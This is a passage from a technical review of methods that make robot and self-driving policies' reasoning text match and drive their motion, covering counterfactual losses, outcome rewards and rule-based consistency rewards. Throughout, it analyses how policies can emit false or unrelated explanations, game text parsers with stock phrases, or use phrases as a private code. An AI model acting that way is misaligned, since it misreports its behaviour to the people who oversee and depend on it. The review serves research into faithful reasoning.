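PARC averages *d* over 15 time steps and eight coordinates, seven for the arm's joints and one for the gripper. It sets *m* to 0.3 in normalised units and adds the penalty to the ordinary loss with a weight of 1.

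To see the effect, reduce the motion to one number. The demonstration moved 0.60 towards the marker, and the false trace begins "Do not grasp the marker". If the noise is 0.20 and the predicted velocity is −0.35, the estimated motion is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. This is only 0.05 from the demonstration, so the penalty is (0.30 − 0.05)², or 0.0625. Other predictions would give:

| Predicted motion under the false trace | Distance from 0.60 | Penalty |
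|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |

The loss removes the shortcut to the extent that a policy that ignores the text can no longer reach the lowest loss. To do so, a policy must predict 0.60 with the true trace and a value at least 0.30 away with the false one, even though the image is the same and only the text differs.

### Sensitivity without obedience

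The last two rows of the table have the same penalty, although the arm stops short of the marker at 0.30 and drives past or into it at 0.90. Training lowers a prediction of 0.55 and raises a prediction of 0.65, because the loss pushes the motion further to whichever side of the demonstration it is already on, regardless of what the text states. Causal dependence, as defined earlier, requires the motion to change in the stated direction, but this loss trains the policy only to change the motion.

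The false traces are also all versions of the same paragraph, which opens with "Do not grasp the" and the name of the object. The training code identifies false traces by matching those words. A policy could therefore satisfy the loss by detecting the opening and shifting its motion by 0.3 in any direction, without distinguishing "left" from "right".

The counterfactual loss might only need to get the action expert to use the text. Ordinary training could then teach it what the words mean, since the other 95% of examples pair true traces with the motions they describe and so contain information about direction. This is plausible, but showing it would take an edit test in which changing the trace to describe a different movement makes the arm perform that movement.

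*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a run-time method with the opposite strengths. It predicts the motion once with the user's instruction and once from the images alone, then multiplies the difference by a factor ω:

a = a_images + ω · (a_text − a_images)

If a car would drive at 10 metres per second from the images alone and at 9 with "slow down", setting ω to 3 gives 10 + 3 · (9 − 10) = 7. Unlike PARC's loss, this keeps the direction of the text's influence. But it also magnifies an influence in the wrong direction, and it does nothing if the policy ignores the text altogether.

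### Where PARC's gains come from

PARC reports that π0.5's success rate on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, rose from 28.0% to 45.3% with standard instructions and from 15.2% to 45.1% with vague ones. On a physical robot, its success rate on tasks that required reasoning or many steps rose by 82.2 percentage points. The near-identical final scores for standard and vague instructions suggest that the trace supplies what a vague instruction leaves out, and therefore that the arm's motion depends at least partly on the trace.

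At run time, however, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, generates the trace from the camera images and the instruction. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the policies' own language components were less reliable at generating traces than at using them. The second model's interpretation of the scene therefore contributes to the gains. Agreement between the trace and the arm's motion would mean that the policy followed another model's output, not that the trace reports how the policy reached its decision.

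Three ablations on RoboLab-120 help to explain the gains:

- Replacing the external model while keeping π0.5's weights fixed left success roughly the same.
- Retraining π0.5 on different parts of the trace indicated that the causal explanation and the stated action both contribute. The field for unwanted effects helped as part of a full explanation but not necessarily alone, which the researchers attribute to its ruling out an outcome without specifying a movement. The counterfactual loss has the same limitation.
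- Training the whole policy worked better than training only the part that produces motion. Their interpretation is that errors in the motion need to reshape the language features, which is an argument against blocking the action expert's gradient when the aim is to make motion depend on text.

None of these ablations removes the counterfactual loss, so they do not show how much of π0.5's improvement it accounts for.

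The researchers also tried the loss on a second policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which predicts future camera images along with its actions. The loss produced no measurable gain, and they left it out. Cosmos3 still improved with the new traces, from 36.8% to 48.8% on the standard instructions. Even without the loss, it produced distinct motions when given conflicting traces. The researchers attribute this to its larger language component, which has 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in π0.5.

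Cosmos3 and π0.5 differ in how they receive the trace as well as in size. Cosmos3 receives it as a continuation of its instruction, through an input it had already learned to use. π0.5 receives it through a newly added encoder whose output starts at zero, so its action expert had to learn to use the trace from scratch. Either difference is consistent with the loss creating sensitivity to text and adding little where that sensitivity already exists.

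Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn that making motion depend more on the text can also let the external model's mistakes affect the arm's movements. Their software checks each trace for length, format and certain required phrases, but not for truth. If a trace fails the check or arrives late, the arm continues with the previous one, which may describe a scene that has since changed.

One of the required phrases is "must not", so every accepted trace includes a warning, for example against knocking over the pot. These warnings are the closest thing in PARC to a safety statement. The counterfactual loss does not train the arm to follow them, because its false traces only forbid grasping the target.

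## Rewarding reasoning by the action it leads to

The losses in the previous section require a false trace (PARC) or a simulated path (SimLingo) to compare with the text. Reinforcement learning can work without either. The policy generates its own reasoning and then a motion, and training scores only the motion.

The text still changes, because GRPO gives each sample a single advantage and applies it to every token, including the words of the trace. With *A* for the advantage and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights, each sample contributes

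A · [∇ log π(z | o) + ∇ log π(a | z, o)]

to the update, leaving aside the terms that keep each step small. The first term acts on the trace and the second on the motion given that trace. Over many samples, traces that lead to good motion should become more common, and no annotator has to judge whether a sentence is sensible.

### Scoring action tokens in RoboAlign

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAlign*, used such a reward to prepare Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters, for robot control. The model first had to learn to output motion as tokens. An encoding called FAST converts a chunk of arm movements into frequencies, rounds them and packs the result into a short sequence drawn from about 2,000 new tokens. Training had three stages:

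1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 2.28 million examples, of which 400,000 paired an image and instruction from Bridge V2 with the matching action tokens. Another 76,000 contained step-by-step reasoning about other questions. Without these, the reasoning before an action shrank to a phrase such as "Go to the cup", which left reinforcement learning little variety to select from.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model generated five responses to each of 12,800 Bridge examples. Each response was a reasoning text followed by action tokens, and GRPO favoured those with higher rewards.
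3. To turn the model into a policy, the researchers froze it and trained a new action expert on its internal state, separately for each benchmark.

The reward in the second stage is

r = (r_f + r_a) / 2

Here r_f is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. The accuracy r_a is the number of correct action tokens before the first mistake, divided by the length of the correct sequence. For the instruction to move an orange cloth to the top of the right burner, the correct sequence was 486, 265, 268, 116, 269. The first row below is the model's output before reinforcement learning, the middle row is an invented case, and the last row has the score the model reached after reinforcement learning.

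| Generated tokens | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 266, 709, 268, 116, 269 | 0/5 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| 486, 265, 268, 300, 269 | 3/5 | (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 |
| 486, 265, 268, 116, 269 | 5/5 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 |

The first output gets no reward for its three correct tokens at the end. This is harsh but defensible, because one token can stand for several numbers and an early mistake can shift the position of everything after it. The reward depends on the format of the reasoning text but not on its content, so a trace about a bowl of fruit would get the same reward as one about the cloth if the same tokens followed.

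| Training | LIBERO | CALVIN (tasks completed in a row, out of five) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 73.9% | 2.16 | 32.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.7% | 1.89 | 55.2% |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning | 86.8% | 2.57 | 66.7% |

CALVIN, another set of simulated tasks, gives the robot chains of five instructions. The abstract of *RoboAlign* reports a 17.5% improvement on LIBERO over supervised baselines, but that figure matches the relative gain over the original model. The reinforcement learning stage raised the LIBERO score from 78.7% to 86.8%, a relative gain of about 10%. That is still a large gain for one hour of training, after 30 hours of supervised fine-tuning on the same hardware. When Kim and colleagues instead gave the model more supervised training on the same number of examples, with reasoning labels in the style of Zawalski and colleagues,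 its LIBERO score fell to 67.7%.

The reasoning also became more specific. Before reinforcement learning, the trace for the orange cloth listed approaching, grasping and moving it. Afterwards, the trace included aligning and closing the gripper, along with a statement that the gripper already seemed aligned. The reward did not include a check of that statement against the image.

The finished robot does not need the reasoning text either. Its action expert takes the internal state from the model's 18th layer, and *RoboAlign* describes no reasoning trace at run time. The success rates therefore show that training the model to reason towards correct actions improved its representations. In a version built on a newer model, a simple classifier used the internal state to identify which of 32 stages a task had reached. It was correct 69.8% of the time, up from 43.2% before reinforcement learning.

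### Task success as the reward in DeepThinkVLA

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that reasoning learned by imitation only copies the style of the annotations, and that rewarding task success links the reasoning causally to the action.

DeepThinkVLA generates its reasoning trace one token at a time, because each word depends on the words before it. A motion's values can be predicted together, so the policy then fills 70 empty slots in a single pass, one for each of seven control values at ten time steps. Every slot can attend to the images, the instruction, the trace and all the other slots.

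Adding the same reasoning labels to π0-FAST, a policy that generates everything in sequence, lowered its LIBERO success rate from 85.5% to 81.3% and made it four times slower. DeepThinkVLA reached 96.8% after supervised training, at 1.4 times the original running time. Yin and colleagues attribute the entire gain from 81.3% to 96.8% to the matched decoding. The same design trained without any reasoning reached 92.7%, so the reasoning text contributes less than this comparison suggests.

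Parallel decoding also makes reinforcement learning affordable, since the policy has to attempt whole tasks in simulation many times over. Each attempt receives

R = α_s · success + α_f · format

where both terms are 0 or 1 and the two α are weights. No part of the reward concerns what the text means. An attempt contains many traces and many chunks of motion, and all of them share one advantage. If the arm drops a block, generates a false account of where it landed, and recovers anyway, training reinforces the false account along with the recovery. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised policy helps to keep the traces well formed.

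Reinforcement learning raised success on RoboTwin 2.0, a harder simulated benchmark, from 52.5% to 59.3%. On LIBERO, the average was already high and rose from 96.8% to 97.0%. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning on their physical robot, where failed grasps would have been unsafe.

Their main evidence for a causal link is a test that changes the arm's joint limits, so that the same plan requires a different movement. The supervised policy's success rate fell by 32.0 points, about the same as the 31.6-point drop for π0-FAST, which has no reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the success rate fell by 24.4 points, or by 27.7 when they masked the reasoning trace. They conclude that the reward made the trace relevant to the action.

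But they also masked the supervised policy's trace, and they trained a version without text through both stages. Setting those results side by side gives a different picture:

| Success rate | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO, trained and run without text | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| Standard LIBERO, with text | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Changed joint limits, text masked | 60.5% | 68.8% |
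| Changed joint limits, with text | 64.8% | 72.6% |

With the new joint limits, the text added 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 after. On the standard tasks, it added 4.1 points before and 3.2 after. These changes are too small to show that the text came to matter less, but they give no sign that it came to matter more. Under the new limits, the policy improved by about eight points with or without the text. The text helped both before and after reinforcement learning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that supervised reasoning had no effect. Masking cannot show the direction of the text's influence, which the edits in *When Reasoning Helps Action* give reason to doubt.

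Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 traces from the trained policy and found no unexpected objects in 99.4% of them. The check used word lists, so a trace that described the butter as being on the wrong side of the basket would have passed.

*VLA-Thinker* (2026) also uses GRPO with a task-success reward to train a policy that can request more visual evidence partway through its reasoning.

### Rewarding a planned path

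The reward can also apply to a plan instead of an executed motion. In *ThinkAct* (2025), a language model reasons in text and then predicts the path a gripper should take across the camera image. The rewards depend on that path, and *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering whether it reaches the goal and how well it follows the reference trajectory. A separate action model then learns to move the robot from an internal encoding of the plan. The reasoning model stays frozen during this step, so the arm's actual movements never affect the text.

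Huang and colleagues later replaced the written reasoning, about 250 words and word fragments, with six continuous vectors trained to carry the information in the best of a teacher model's reasoning traces. A second network can turn the vectors back into sentences, but the robot does not need it to act. In simulated two-armed tasks, the new version succeeded 65.7% of the time, against 62.4% for ThinkAct, and it ran about nine times faster than the larger ThinkAct model. Language may have helped during training, since the vectors were trained on readable reasoning, but the benefit at run time did not depend on readable text.

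### Keeping the text that predicts the demonstrated action

R&B-EnCoRe, the method in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026), applies the same criterion without reinforcement learning. It filters the reasoning labels attached to demonstrations and trains a new policy on what remains.

For robot arms they started with seven kinds of text: the plan, the visible objects, the current subtask, the next movement, the gripper's position, and separate explanations of the subtask and the movement. They dropped kinds at random to produce traces of varying length and content. One network then learned two roles. In the first, written *p*, it generates a trace and an action from the observation, as the finished policy will. In the second, *q*, it receives the demonstrated action as well and generates a trace to account for it. For each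 demonstration, *q* proposes several traces, and each trace has the weight

w(z) = p(z, a | o) / q(z | o, a)

The method keeps one trace, chosen at random in proportion to these weights. Suppose the arm moved left, and *q* assigns a probability of 0.10 each to "move left" and to a list of every object in the sink. If *p* assigns a joint probability with the demonstrated action of 0.06 to "move left" and 0.02 to the list, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so the method keeps "move left" three times out of four. Ganai and colleagues prove that, on average, the weights measure how much a kind of text brings the model's predicted actions closer to the demonstrated ones.

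In a summary of the work, the Stanford AI Lab writes, "Good reasoning is whatever best explains why the expert action was correct." The formula's weights measure something narrower. They identify text that helps this network predict the action, whether or not the text explains it. By Bayes' rule, the formula's numerator equals p(a | o) · p(z | o, a). If *q* matched p(z | o, a) exactly, those two terms would cancel, every trace would have the same weight, and the choice among traces would be random. The weights differ only because the network is imperfect at one role or the other.

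Filtering the text improved the policies. On LIBERO-90, the filtered text gave a success rate of 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for all seven kinds of text and 75.9% for none, and it halved the length of the traces. On a physical arm, the filtered policy succeeded in 94 of 117 trials and the policy trained on all seven kinds succeeded in 74. Those trials ran with the text switched off for speed, so the larger gain again came from the text's effect on training. When the text was switched on, the filtered policy handled distracting objects much better and took about three seconds per step instead of more than five. In driving, filtering human-designed reasoning cut the average collision rate from 0.38% to 0.30%.

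For robot arms, as in the ERVLA experiments, the filter favoured short statements of movement, subtask and gripper position over longer explanations, which Ganai and colleagues call redundant justifications. They are right as far as prediction is concerned, because once the text contains "slow down", adding "because a cyclist is ahead" may not improve the predicted path. A passenger, however, would also want to know the reason. The filter is also fairly coarse. When the researchers added subjective remarks about the weather to data for walking and wheeled robots, about 37% of the filtered traces still contained them, compared with the half that would remain if they were dropped at random.

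### When a better action says little about the text

In all these methods, the action score doesn't measure whether the action causally depends on the reasoning text or whether the text is grounded. Text must meet both conditions to be meaningful, so a higher score isn't enough to show that it is.

Take the cyclist again, with a reward of 1 for braking and no reward for agreement:

| Generated text | Generated motion | Reward | Advantage |
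|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead, slowing | Brakes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Cyclist ahead, slowing | Keeps speed | 0 | −0.5 |
| Road clear, keeping speed | Brakes | 1 | +0.5 |
| Road clear, keeping speed | Keeps speed | 0 | −0.5 |

The third sample combines a false statement with a motion that contradicts it, yet training reinforces this sample as strongly as the first. Each sentence receives +0.5 once and −0.5 once, so the updates to the wording cancel out, while braking becomes more likely. In general, if the motion does not depend on the text, the first term of the update averages to zero, and the policy can reach the highest possible reward with any text. Any change in the wording then comes from chance or from weights shared by the text and the motion.

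In the same algebra, the first term favours traces that lead to success when the text affects the motion. This is an advantage of outcome rewards over joint supervision, which trains the policy to produce the annotator's text whether or not it helps. But outcome rewards improve the choice of text only when the motion already depends on it, and a policy can also gain reward by getting better at acting from the images alone.

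If the text does raise the score, it might do so by giving the network more computation. Each generated token adds another pass through the network, and later passes can use the internal state it produces. This matters in a design such as DeepThinkVLA, which produces all 70 action values in one pass and so can work step by step only in the trace. The intermediate results need not correspond to what the words mean. In Chen and colleagues' test, meaningless tokens made the policy worse, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. But their policy had learned by imitation and had not been trained with rewards to use extra tokens.

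The text could also work as a private code, in which phrases don't have their ordinary meanings. Suppose a policy brakes after "slowing" and accelerates after "speeding up". If the two phrases were swapped everywhere, both in what the policy generates and in how its motion responds to them, it would generate "speeding up" near the cyclist and brake. Its motion would be identical in every scene and its format just as good, so it would earn exactly the same reward. The motion would still depend on the text, but in the opposite direction from the one the text states. The supervised training beforehand and the penalty for straying from that starting point favour the ordinary meanings, but an outcome reward does not. Training is unlikely to find such a complete reversal, but an outcome reward can't detect smaller shifts in meaning either.

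In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) design a method to address this problem. They argue that better action prediction does not by itself show that the reasoning is good. They rely partly on research into language models, including *Outcome rewards do not guarantee verifiable or causally important reasoning* by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026). According to Wu and colleagues, this research shows that outcome rewards can make final answers more accurate without reliably making the reasoning faithful. They expect robot policies to have the same problem.

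One remedy is to make reasoning usable by more than one model. The policy generates continuous vectors instead of text, and during training a second model has to predict the correct action from the same vectors. Average success on a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, and removing the second model's check reduced the gains. But people cannot read the vectors, and because the second model is a running average of the first one's weights, the two could share a code that passes the check but that nothing else can interpret.

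Even a rise in agreement would not settle the matter. Foutter and colleagues trained one policy with a reward for its trajectory alone, and its text and motion came to agree more often. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen without any link between them. Suppose the right choice is always either to brake or to continue, the text is right 90% of the time, and the motion is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

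0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.66

If training raises the motion's accuracy to 90% and doesn't change the text, agreement rises to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, even though the motion still doesn't depend on the text.

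## Rewarding a rule-checked match between statement and trajectory

A policy's action score can rise even if its text does not match its motion, so some developers reward the match directly. The simplest method uses a fixed rule to convert the trajectory into meta-actions and compare them with the behaviour stated in the reasoning trace. NVIDIA used such a rule alongside two other rewards in the reinforcement learning stage of *Alpamayo-R1*, and measured the effect of adding them.

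### Three rewards for one output

GRPO scores each generated trace and trajectory on the sum of three rewards.

A large model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or NVIDIA's own Cosmos-Reason, sets the reasoning reward by grading the generated trace from 0 to 5. It receives the latest camera images, the generated trace and the reference trace from the Chain of Causation dataset, but not the trajectory. A grade of 5 means that the generated trace fully matches the reference in behaviour and causes, 3 means roughly correct behaviour with incomplete or slightly wrong reasoning, and 1 means the wrong behaviour. If the reference is "slow down for the cyclist ahead", the trace "road clear, keeping speed" should get about 1. NVIDIA argues that large models can check driving explanations reliably even when they are poor at writing them. Because the grade measures closeness to the reference, it also rewards traces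 that repeat the reference's mistakes.

The consistency reward is 1 if the trace matches the trajectory and 0 otherwise.

The trajectory reward concerns only the motion. With *x* for the planned path, *x\** for the human driver's path and *J* for jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), it is

r_traj = λ₁ · ‖x − x\*‖² + λ₂ · [collision] + λ₃ · J(x)

where [collision] is 1 if the path hits something and 0 if it does not. All three terms measure things to avoid, so the weights λ have to be negative. As in DeepThinkVLA, a penalty also keeps the policy close to its supervised starting point.

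### From a path and a sentence to a 1 or a 0

The consistency rule works in four steps:

1. Software converts the trajectory into meta-actions for speed and steering. A path that slows behind the cyclist might become "gentle decelerate, maintain speed" and "go straight".
2. A parser looks in the trace for the intended behaviour, using the closed list of driving decisions from the labelling stage. "Yielding to the cyclist, keeping lane" contains one decision about speed and one about steering.
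3. The rule compares text and trajectory on both axes and gives 1 only if both match. If the car brakes but also swings left, the reward is 0.
4. If the parser finds no decision from the list, the reward is 0. "The cyclist ahead calls for caution" therefore earns nothing, however the car moves.

The third step is difficult because one decision can cover several meta-actions. For example, a left lane change may consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten the car, and then going straight. NVIDIA does not specify which sequences count as a match, or how much a car must slow down before "maintain speed" becomes "gentle decelerate".

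*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact thresholds for a similar rule. Its driving policy states its decision as two labels in a fixed format, such as "decelerate" and "straight", and then predicts a five-second path. Software measures the slope of the car's speed over that path. A slope of −0.448 metres per second squared or lower counts as "decelerate", 0.429 or higher counts as "accelerate", and anything in between counts as "keep". "Stop" applies only if the car hardly moves throughout the five seconds. For steering, the rule merges labels that cannot be distinguished from the path alone, so a left turn and a left lane change both count as "left".

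A car travelling at 10 metres per second can satisfy "decelerate" by losing 2.24 metres per second over the five seconds. It still covers about 44 metres, compared with 50 at a steady speed. An emergency stop gets the same label, though a passenger who reads "slowing for the cyclist" would care mostly about how much the car slows.

### What each reward changed

NVIDIA tested combinations of the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The figures below come from the most likely of six outputs. A close encounter means the car comes too near another road user. The safety reward penalises unsafe or physically implausible paths.

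| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Consistency score | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone improved the text but made it agree less with the motion. NVIDIA attributes this to the policy learning to produce fluent text without acting on it. In one of its examples, a car neared a construction site and the supervised model generated text about keeping its speed and lane. After reinforcement learning, the text mentioned nudging right to avoid the barriers. If the planned path had stayed straight in both cases, the improved text would no longer have matched it.

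Adding the consistency reward raised the score to 0.85. At a stop sign, the supervised model's trace described slowing, stopping and then accelerating, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. The retrained model's path completed the sequence. ADE also fell, to 1.92 metres, which is surprising because neither of the two rewards used measured distance to the human driver's path.

A small example may explain this. Suppose GRPO samples four outputs near the cyclist. The reasoning reward is the grade divided by 5, so "slowing" earns 1 and "keeping speed" earns 0.2. The safety reward is −1 for keeping speed and 0 for braking. The last three columns show each output's advantage.

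| Text | Motion | Consistency reward | Advantage, reasoning only | Advantage, reasoning and consistency | Advantage, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Brakes | 1 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Slowing | Keeps speed | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Keeping speed | Keeps speed | 1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Keeping speed | Brakes | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

On consistency alone, the unsafe matching pair again earns as much as the safe one. (NVIDIA's version of GRPO converts the advantages into positive weights that add up to 1, which keeps them in the same order.)

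With the reasoning reward alone, text about slowing becomes more common, but the two outputs that contain it have the same advantage whether or not the car brakes. Adding the consistency reward gives the output that brakes a higher advantage than the one that keeps speed. Text about slowing still becomes more common, so the car should brake more often, even though no reward is given for braking itself. This may be why ADE fell. The reference traces fit the human driver's path, so a policy that learns to reproduce them and to move accordingly ends up closer to that path.

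The lowest advantage in the same column, −0.9, goes to the car that brakes after the text "keeping speed", although braking was right. So when the text is wrong, the consistency reward encourages motion that is wrong in the same way. That would fit the rise in close encounters from 5.8% to 6.2%, but NVIDIA gives no margins of error for these rates, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The fall to 3.7% with the safety reward is more convincing. In the example, too, only the truthful, braking output is above average with the safety reward.

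Each update requires several outputs per scene and a call to the judge for each of them, so NVIDIA selected its training scenes carefully. It converted the rewards in a group into probabilities,

p_i = exp(β · r_i) / Σⱼ exp(β · r_j)

and preferred scenes where these differed most from the policy's own probabilities, mixed with a similar number of random scenes. With all three rewards and β = 1, the truthful, braking output above has a probability of 68%. If the policy instead favoured writing "slowing" and keeping its speed, the scene would be a priority for training.

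### The same rule as reward and measurement

*Alpamayo-R1* defines no measure of consistency other than its reward rule, so its reported consistency score is almost certainly the average of that rule's 0s and 1s. Its reasoning grades come from the same kind of judge as its reasoning reward. Zheng and colleagues state that they compute agreement the same way as their reward. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) also uses the same rules to reward a driving model and to score it.

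A higher score of this kind shows that training achieved what it optimised. Whether a person comparing the text with the motion would find fewer contradictions is a separate question, partly because unparseable text counts as a mismatch. The score is a product of two rates:

score = (share of traces that parse) × (share of those that match)

If 73% of traces parse and 85% of those match, the score is 0.62. If training only taught the policy to phrase every trace so that the parser recognises it, and the match rate stayed the same, the score would rise to 0.85 without any change in the motion. NVIDIA reports only the overall score. The fall in ADE shows that the motion did change, so better phrasing cannot explain the whole gain, but it could explain part of it. Some of the drop to 0.53 might likewise come from richer reasoning that the parser failed to recognise.

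The policy in *DriveMA* states its decision in a fixed format, which makes the decision easy to parse correctly. That may be one reason its agreement was already 91.31% before reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA also does not specify whether it computed the consistency score from the path that the language model generates as tokens or from the action expert's path, which the car follows. The reward seems to apply to the token path, because GRPO needs the probability of each output and *Alpamayo-R1* explains that encoding the trajectory as discrete tokens makes this kind of training easier.

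A check that training never optimises would be stronger evidence. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), which trains vision-language models on visual puzzles, has a separate model judge whether each rationale supports the final answer, and uses the result only for monitoring. Agreement tended to rise early in training but could decline later, even while the puzzle reward improved. In driving, the low agreement (13%) that Nguyen and colleagues measured near a stopped car came from Alpamayo 1.5, a later model that had been through reinforcement learning. They used different scenes and a different rule, so their figure does not refute the 0.85, but it suggests that the score may not carry over to other tests.

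### How text can satisfy a parser

Because unrecognised text earns 0, the consistency reward favours stock phrases. NVIDIA's policies already use them because NVIDIA built its labels from a small set of verbs. Two of its published traces, from different intersections, both contain "accelerates and continues straight, maintaining lane position". However, the parser may need only a recognised phrase. A trace could include "yielding, keeping lane" and then contradict itself in the next sentence. If the rule uses only the first phrase, the contradiction does not lower the reward.

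The validator in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* compares the rationale with the final meta-action only when the rationale contains certain verbs of intention, so a model could avoid the penalty by writing vague rationales. The validator also checks the rationale against the meta-action label, not the car's path, so it cannot detect when the car fails to carry out that action.

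A policy can also earn the reward by choosing commitments that fit most motions. NVIDIA's closed list includes maintaining or reaching a target speed on an open road, keeping a safe gap to the vehicle in front, and staying in lane. A car might maintain or reach a target speed by accelerating, braking or doing neither. If the rule accepts all three, the statement can hardly be wrong, and a passenger learns very little from it about what the car will do next. Even a precise label can score well if the motion it describes is common. If the car keeps its speed 80% of the time, a policy that always writes "keeping speed" would match its own motion on speed 80% of the time.

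*Commit2Drive* has the driving policy make a more specific commitment, stating one of four speed decisions and a target value, such as "slow down" with a final speed of 6 metres per second. A fixed rule can compute both from any trajectory. The method uses losses instead of a reward, and one of them grows with the gap between the target and the planned value, so a planned final speed of 7.5 metres per second would be penalised for the difference of 1.5. The trained policy contradicted its own decision in 1.8% of frames. That percentage counts only mismatches among the four decisions, so a car that slows far less than it stated would still count as consistent.

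A more detailed speed label would tell a passenger more, but the policy is more likely to get it wrong. Zheng and colleagues found this when they divided the five-second speed label into shorter steps. One label for the whole period allowed four patterns, while a label for each second produced 221 in the training data. Shorter steps made the predicted path more accurate when they supplied the correct labels, but this benefit disappeared when the policy had to predict the labels itself, so they kept the single label.

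The rule also does not check the stated cause. "Slowing for the cyclist", "slowing for the parked van" and "slowing for the red light" all state the same decision about speed, so they earn the same consistency reward when the car brakes, even if there is no van and no light. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning that can output its meta-actions directly. Using these labels would remove the need to parse a sentence, but comparing them with the path still would not test the explanation.

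### Whether the other rewards fill the gaps

NVIDIA could reply that the consistency rule was meant to work alongside other rewards. The reasoning grade should fall when the trace is vague or names the wrong cause, and the trajectory reward should fall when the motion matches the text but is dangerous. The ablation supports this. The reasoning grade stayed at 4.5 when the consistency reward was added, so the policy did not become more consistent by writing text that the judge considered much worse. Adding the safety reward then cut close encounters to 3.7%, while the consistency score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

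*DriveMA* provides similar evidence from a different policy. Its trajectory reward uses scores that human experts gave to possible paths, with higher scores being better. Another reward checks whether the stated label matches what the human driver did.

| Rewards | Agreement | Expert-based score | Same score, hard scenes | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 91.31% | 7.893 | 7.189 | 2.774 m |
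| Trajectory | 88.50% | 8.009 | 7.146 | 2.627 m |
| Trajectory and consistency | 98.80% | 8.052 | 7.029 | 2.674 m |
| Trajectory, consistency and correct label | 98.79% | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.616 m |

Adding the consistency reward to the trajectory reward raised agreement by about ten points but slightly worsened the score on hard scenes and the ADE. Also rewarding correct labels reversed both setbacks and left agreement unchanged. The differences in driving quality are small, but they fit the cyclist example, in which making motion follow the text helps only if the text is right.

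The rewards complement each other only if a developer uses all of them. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced training scripts that let developers choose their own rewards for reasoning, trajectory quality and the alignment between the two. NVIDIA's *How to Post-Train Autonomous Vehicle Models in Closed Loop* suggests a simple first reward for training in a simulator where the policy controls the car. It gives credit for progress and subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road and straying from the recorded path, but it does not score the text. In *DriveMA*, training on the trajectory alone lowered agreement from 91.31% to 88.50%, although Foutter and colleagues saw agreement rise under such a reward. A developer who starts this way therefore cannot assume that the text and trajectory will continue to match as well as they did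 before.

Because the three rewards are added together, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Suppose the first output in the cyclist example read "slowing for the parked van" and there was no van. The judge might give it a 2 for largely inconsistent reasoning, which would lower its total reward from 2.0 to 1.4. The group's average would be 0.45, so the output would still have an advantage of +0.95, the highest of the four. Training would reinforce the false explanation along with the braking. To discourage the false explanation, the group would need an output that brakes and correctly names the cyclist, but a policy that rarely detects cyclists may not generate one.

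The consistency reward may also do harm that none of these scores measure. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about driving, found that Alpamayo 1.5 lost 33.7 percentage points on its causal questions. It names the consistency reward as a probable cause, suggesting that tying the reasoning to familiar driving actions weakens the model's ability to answer open-ended questions. No one has tested this by training the same model without the reward. Another policy appears to have lost 8.7 points from supervised driving training alone, so the consistency reward is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

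The three rewards compare the text with a reference text, the text with the motion, and the motion with safe, human driving. None of them tests whether the text affects the motion, so a policy that generates the text and the motion independently from the same camera feed could still earn the highest total reward.

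## Rewarding agreement judged by a learned critic

NVIDIA's rule checks whether the decision in a trace matches the path, but not the reason given for the decision. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the reason as well. Pinocchio is a vision-language model that estimates how likely the parts of a trace are to fit the image, each other and the path. GRPO then uses those estimates as a reward.

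### Better paths without better text

A comparison of two Alpamayo checkpoints, saved before and after reinforcement learning, motivated the work. The researchers ran both on the same 200 scenes. An annotator looked at each image alongside the two checkpoints' reasoning and judged whether the reasoning differed in substance and whether each version fit the scene. Separately, the researchers computed which checkpoint's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

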